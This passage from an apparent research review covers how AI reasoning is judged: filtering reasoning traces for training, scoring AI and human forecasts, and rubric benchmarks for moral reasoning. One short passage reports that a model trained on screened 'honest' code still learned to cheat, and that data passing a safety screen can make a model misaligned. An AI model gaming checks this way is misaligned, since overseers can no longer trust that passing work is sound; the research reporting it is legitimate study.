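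Sample size may matter less than it seems in Fan and colleagues' experiment. When they trained another model on 200, 500, 800 or 1,000 examples, its accuracy on a third competition stayed between 46.7% and 52.5%, with no steady rise. Trace length is harder to rule out as a factor, because its standard deviation was about 36,300 tokens in their full set but only 8,300 among traces with right answers.

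It isn't clear whether losing long traces helps or hurts. Fan and colleagues think the long traces contained exploration useful for hard problems. Tang and colleagues deliberately removed very long traces because they found that these tended to be repetitive. Both may be right about their own data, since a trace can be long because the problem is hard or because the model is repeating itself.

### Good training data that people find hard to follow

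Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of reasoning trace as training data. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using facts supplied with each question. The first kind came from DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers kept only the traces with right answers. GPT-4o-mini produced the second and third kinds by turning these traces into short summaries and into explanations of the answer. For the fourth kind, a program produced correct traces by extracting the relevant facts.

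The researchers then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, to rate five examples on scales from 1 to 5:

| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
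| Accuracy of models after training | Highest in three of four models | Intermediate | Intermediate | Among the lowest |

The paper calls the ratings medians, but values such as 4.84 look more like averages.

R1's traces were the best training data for every model except Qwen3-8B, yet people found them the hardest to follow. The program's traces had the highest ratings and were among the worst training data. In this experiment, filtering traces by how clear people found them would have removed the most useful ones.

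People rated whether they could follow a trace and whether it seemed complete, but the study didn't check R1's steps for errors, so this is evidence about perceived quality rather than validity. The program's traces were correct, but they also differed in form from R1's, which were often very long. Deliberately incorrect traces did about as badly as the program's correct ones, so form may have mattered more than correctness here.

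### What a filter's success shows

If training on filtered data produces a better model, the filter has kept more useful examples, but not necessarily ones with sounder reasoning. The examples may be more direct, suit the model better or cover a better mix of problems. The maze experiments showed that a trace can be useful for training even if it isn't valid for its problem.

A model trained on the honest code learned to cheat even though every example had passed a check for cheating, so the check must have missed something that mattered. The problem also occurs outside code. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

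A stronger test of process filtering would use pairs of solutions to the same problem, written by the same model. Both solutions would reach the right answer and be similar in length, but experts would choose pairs in which one solution's reasoning is sound and the other's is flawed. Researchers could then train one model on the sound solutions and another on the flawed ones. If the first model did better on new problems, the sound reasoning in its training data would be the most likely cause.

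None of these experiments went that far. Wu and colleagues came closest, because both of their sets contained the same number of runs, all with right outcomes. Their results are good evidence that an AI grader can pick out runs worth imitating, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from sound reasoning and how much from efficiency.

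## Judging reasoning when the outcome is unknown or disputed

Outcome filtering works only if someone knows the right answer. When a model makes a forecast, nobody knows how it will turn out, and people may never agree on the answer to a moral question. Forecasting is easier to study because researchers can grade the reasoning before the event and check the forecast afterwards.

### What a single forecast can show

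Forecasters usually give probabilities, which researchers often grade with the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

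Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 70%. A careful forecaster says 70% and an overconfident one says 90%. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets the better (lower) score, 0.01 against 0.09. If it doesn't, the careful forecaster does, 0.49 against 0.81. The overconfident forecaster gets the better score 70% of the time despite judging the evidence worse, so a grader with outcome bias would usually prefer that forecaster's reasoning. Over many such questions, the careful forecaster averages 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.25. But scores vary so much by chance that it takes about 84 independent questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error.

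Bad scores on some questions are also normal, because any forecast on the wrong side of 50% scores worse than a constant 50% forecast. A forecaster who always said 25% or 75%, and whose probabilities were perfectly accurate, would do worse than the constant forecast on a quarter of questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports a similar share for AI agents, which did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of its questions.

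### Sixty markers of good and bad explanations

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested whether written explanations could be used to predict which forecasts would be accurate. They used 55,463 forecasts, each with an explanation of at least ten words, on 368 yes-or-no questions about world affairs. People made the forecasts in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

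The researchers described 60 reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. The patterns fall into six families:

| Family | Expected with better forecasts | Expected with worse forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | None | Gut feeling, confirmation bias, extreme confidence |
| Analytical reasoning | Using past frequencies, breaking a problem into parts | None |
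| Alignment and discipline | A probability that matches the explanation, attention to the deadline | A probability that doesn't match |
| Evidence | News, data, teammates' insights | None |
| Framing | Verifiable facts, opposing considerations | Vague generalities |
| Attitude to uncertainty | Openness to contrary evidence | Guessing |

GPT-4o scored every explanation on each pattern as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). A regression combined these scores into a single score. The researchers always tested the regression on questions or forecasters they hadn't used to fit it. They measured a forecast's accuracy relative to other recent forecasts on the same question, and a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season.

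The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters, compared with 0.06 and 0.39 for older methods of text analysis. The markers therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts and 26% of the variation between forecasters. The first figure is low because luck affects single forecasts, and averaging over many questions removes much of that luck.

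A forecaster's track record still predicts their overall accuracy better than the markers do. In a comparison across seasons, past accuracy correlated at 0.70 with later accuracy, and the markers at 0.55. For single forecasts, the markers did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.13 for past accuracy. The markers are most useful when a forecaster has no track record.

The markers were better at picking out poor forecasts than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score, accuracy rose by 0.09 between the lowest group and the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 within the middle third and 0.02 within the top third. The results for forecasters were similar but less lopsided.

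The Brier score may be part of the reason. A forecast of 95% scores 0.90 (lower is better) if the event doesn't happen, while raising a forecast from 80% to 95% improves the score by less than 0.04 if it does. Reckless forecasts therefore stand out more than excellent ones. The explanations were also short, with a median of 35 words. That is enough to show that a forecast was a hunch, but probably not enough to show the knowledge that separates an excellent forecaster from a good one.

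Two features of the scoring could have inflated the results. GPT-4o's input included the probability as well as the explanation, and the strongest positive marker was whether the two matched, so the score doesn't measure the text alone. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the outcomes of these old events. Karvetski and colleagues checked for this by applying the same scoring formula to a separate set of forecasts on questions resolved well after the training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.46, so memorized outcomes can't explain most of the effect.

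### Human raters and length

In the last season of the tournament, other forecasters rated how useful some of the explanations were, without seeing the probabilities. In the later set of forecasts, people rated how helpful the explanations were. The correlations with accuracy were:

| | Markers, single forecasts | Human ratings, single forecasts | Markers, forecasters | Human ratings, forecasters |
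|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Human raters in the tournament strongly favored longer explanations. The square root of an explanation's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its rating but −0.03 with the forecast's accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of an inaccurate forecast once the researchers accounted for the other patterns, but it had almost no effect on ratings. Raters may find overconfidence hard to spot when they can't see the forecast's probability.

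Ratings of the later forecasts also correlated with length (0.53), yet they predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did. So human ratings can be informative even when raters overvalue length. Length also correlated weakly (0.24) with how well someone forecast in the tournament, though it was almost useless for predicting the accuracy of a single forecast.

### Would the markers work for AI forecasters?

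People in the tournament often wrote only a line or two, which showed their haste. AI models nearly always write fluent, factual explanations, so some markers may hardly vary between good and bad AI forecasts. To apply the result to AI, researchers would need many AI forecasts on questions resolved after the training cutoffs of both the forecasting model and the scoring model. They would have to refit the formula and check that it works among forecasts from the same model, since otherwise it might only detect the writing style of the better models. They would also need to test whether the explanation influenced the forecast at all.

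Training a model to score well on the markers could also make them less informative. There is limited evidence of this from the tournament, where training seemed to improve people's explanations more visibly than their forecasts. The organisers taught probability to randomly chosen participants, whose explanations then scored higher for statistical reasoning and use of facts. In a sample of 413 new forecasters, the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant, though the sample may have been too small to detect it.

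### Separating research from judgment

An AI forecaster can fail because it didn't find the right evidence or because it misjudged what it found. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, Bench to the Future 2, to separate these two causes. It has 1,417 questions from October 2025, each with about 10,000 saved web pages, so agents can research them later without seeing what happened next. In one test, four models did their own research, and in another, they all received the same research summaries and couldn't search further.

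| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude was the best forecaster when it did its own research, but Gemini was better when both had the same evidence, so Claude's lead seems to come from its research. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of research, because models that search also get several rounds to think.

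Liptay and colleagues also split each score into two parts. Calibration error is the mismatch between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happen. Refinement is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The reported figures roughly fit

Brier score = 0.20 + calibration error − refinement

where 0.20 is about what a forecaster would get by giving every question the same probability, the overall share of events that happened. With its own research, Grok had the smallest calibration error of the four (0.003) but also the lowest refinement (0.039, compared with Claude's 0.073). Its probabilities were honest but not very informative, so good calibration alone is weak evidence of good reasoning.

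Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of Claude's worst forecasts. The researchers chose about half for their bad scores and the rest because a stronger forecasting system they had built did much better. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in only 24 (18%), though this may be an undercount because the researchers kept only errors that recurred when they ran the agent again. Even so, the experts didn't find seriously flawed reasoning in most of these forecasts.

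In one of the 24 cases, the question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and waste bill by the end of 2025. Claude gave it a 30% chance because the house had repeatedly scheduled the bill and never voted on it. None of Claude's 17 searches were about climate, so it missed that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave the house a reason to pass the bill quickly. The stronger system cited the summit in advance and gave 70%, and the bill passed. In a second run, Claude found information about the summit but still gave only 35%, which was a failure of judgment rather than research.

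Comparing Claude with a better forecaster reduces hindsight bias, because the better forecaster wrote its reasons before it could know the result. Some bias remains, because the researchers picked cases by their scores and the better forecaster may sometimes just have been lucky. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't look for forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons.

Research doesn't always give a forecaster an advantage. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents did the reading for experiments, designed them and forecast their results. An AI reader that saw only the original paper and the registered predictions did about as well. The agents' Brier score was better by 0.006, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

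### Scoring evidence and causes separately

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a forecast three kinds of score. The outcome scores compare the answer and its probability with what happened. Source precision is the share of cited articles that also appear in a reference collection. Key-event recall is the share of the five most important events behind the outcome that the agent's diagram of causes includes, with dates no more than a week off.

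Six models averaged 58.7% accuracy without search and 68.8% with it. Also requiring the agents to draw a diagram of causes lowered accuracy to 64.4%. With both search and the diagram, correct forecasts cited relevant sources more often than incorrect ones (62.6% against 48.0%) and covered slightly more of the key events (10.8% against 8.0%).

These scores still depend partly on the outcome, because an AI system that knew the result chose the reference articles and key events after each event. A forecaster who gave excellent reasons to expect a peace deal could score badly if an assassination later ended the talks, because the reference diagram would centre on the assassination. Chi and colleagues accept that the score shows "structured alignment with hindsight" and doesn't prove that the causal reasoning is valid. The references also contain mistakes. Human checkers rejected 23% of a sample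 of 492 events for factual errors such as wrong dates or sources that didn't support them.

Choosing questions more carefully can reduce this problem. *ForeSci* (2026), which tests AI agents' judgments about the future of AI research, includes only questions for which the evidence available at the time could have supported the right answer. It also gives separate scores for factual accuracy, traceable evidence and agreement with later developments.

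Memory can also make a forecaster look skilled. When Chi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 without search, it answered 69.2% of all questions correctly, but only 52.7% of those that opened after its training data ended.

### Consistency checks

Researchers can find some faults in a set of forecasts before any of the events happen, because probabilities have to obey certain rules:

- The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%.
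- An event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December.
- Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is by itself.

Breaking these rules makes forecasts measurably less accurate. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a treaty will pass and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The two Brier scores, where lower is better, add up to 0.34 if the treaty passes and 0.74 if it fails. Changing the forecasts to 60% and 40% lowers these totals to 0.32 and 0.72. The consistent pair scores better either way, so we can tell that the original pair was faulty before the outcome is known.

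But consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. A model that gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day in a desert obeys the rules, because they require forecasts to fit each other, not the evidence. Making forecasts consistent can also make an individual one worse. If the treaty passes, the original 70% was better than the adjusted 60%, even though the adjustment improved the pair overall.

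Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't prove that it's accurate either. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on 200 questions, which they had picked because an earlier model found them difficult. On 36 of them, all eight forecasts were on the right side of 50%, but on 89, none were. Some of those 89 outcomes may simply have been unlikely. But a user who saw eight matching forecasts couldn't have told whether they were on the right side.

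### Rubrics for moral reasoning

No later event can show which answer to a moral dilemma was right, and the public's ratings of AI moral advice partly reflect its style. *MoReBench* (2025) therefore grades a model's reasoning against written criteria. Its 1,000 dilemmas range from whether to eat a friend's unappetising meal to whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

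Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each list. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies what matters, is clear, weighs conflicting considerations, gives helpful options and avoids harmful advice. Each has a weight from 3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). An AI judge decides which criteria a trace meets. As the paper describes the scoring, it amounts to

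score = 100 × (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

with every weight counted as positive. Suppose the good criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and one bad criterion has a weight of −3. A trace that meets the first and third good criteria and avoids the bad one scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 3) / 9, or 78. An empty trace would score 33, because it avoids the bad criterion too. Bad criteria are much rarer in the real benchmark, where an empty trace would score roughly 10.

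On average, the 14 models tested satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. The scores had almost no correlation with performance on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, or with popularity among users (correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22). But with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The study also compares full traces from open models with traces from commercial models that are often only summaries, which may leave out points that would have earned credit.

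In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest. When the researchers corrected for trace length, the largest scored highest in four. They suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, while smaller ones write longer traces that meet more criteria. If so, the uncorrected score partly measures how much a model writes.

### Whose moral views does a rubric contain?

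A list of criteria reflects its writers' views on which considerations matter and how much. About 83% of *MoReBench*'s experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Someone who believes that promises must be kept whatever the consequences could write a coherent argument and still lose points for not discussing the consequences.

The benchmark's criteria are meant to grade the considerations an argument raises and how it handles them, not which side it takes. To test this, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is a perfect score. This is good evidence that the rubrics don't strongly favour one conclusion, although with so small a sample the true difference could be as large as about 0.09. The rubrics could still favour one way of reasoning, since experts with similar training could argue for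 opposite conclusions in the same style. For 150 other examples, the benchmark has separate rubrics for five moral theories, which makes the assumptions behind each score explicit.

Experts' own best arguments also averaged well below full marks, so a model with a similar score may be reasoning as well as the experts.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the rubrics understate what models can do. They asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, while its ordinary answers scored 71% against them. Models often leave out considerations they can identify, which may be reasonable, since a good argument doesn't have to mention everything.

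They also found that many criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. They had AI models rewrite 44% of the criteria to be more general, which raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

That increase doesn't establish that the models reason well, because general criteria are easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. Either small models are nearly as good at moral reasoning as leading ones, or the new criteria no longer measure the difference between them. The original study included weak, middling and strong arguments written by experts, and scoring these with the new criteria would help show which explanation is right. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics don't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the argument before it.

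Rubrics written by models can also favor particular views. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, 2,559 of the criteria that appeared only in the models' rubrics were about framing and practical wisdom, against 542 for the philosophers. For admitting uncertainty, the counts were 829 and 285, while the counts for consequences were similar. Developers train models to sound balanced and cautious, so a model-written rubric may reward the same habits in other models.

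Researchers studying moral competence have since looked for more than a good list of considerations. In a 2026 *Nature* paper cited by Zhu and Lazar, Julia Haas and colleagues argue that current tests show at most that models perform well, not that they have the competence that would justify trusting their moral reasoning. One way to look for competence is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the judgment changes. In another study Zhu and Lazar cite, irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A rubric that grades one answer at a time can't detect such shifts.
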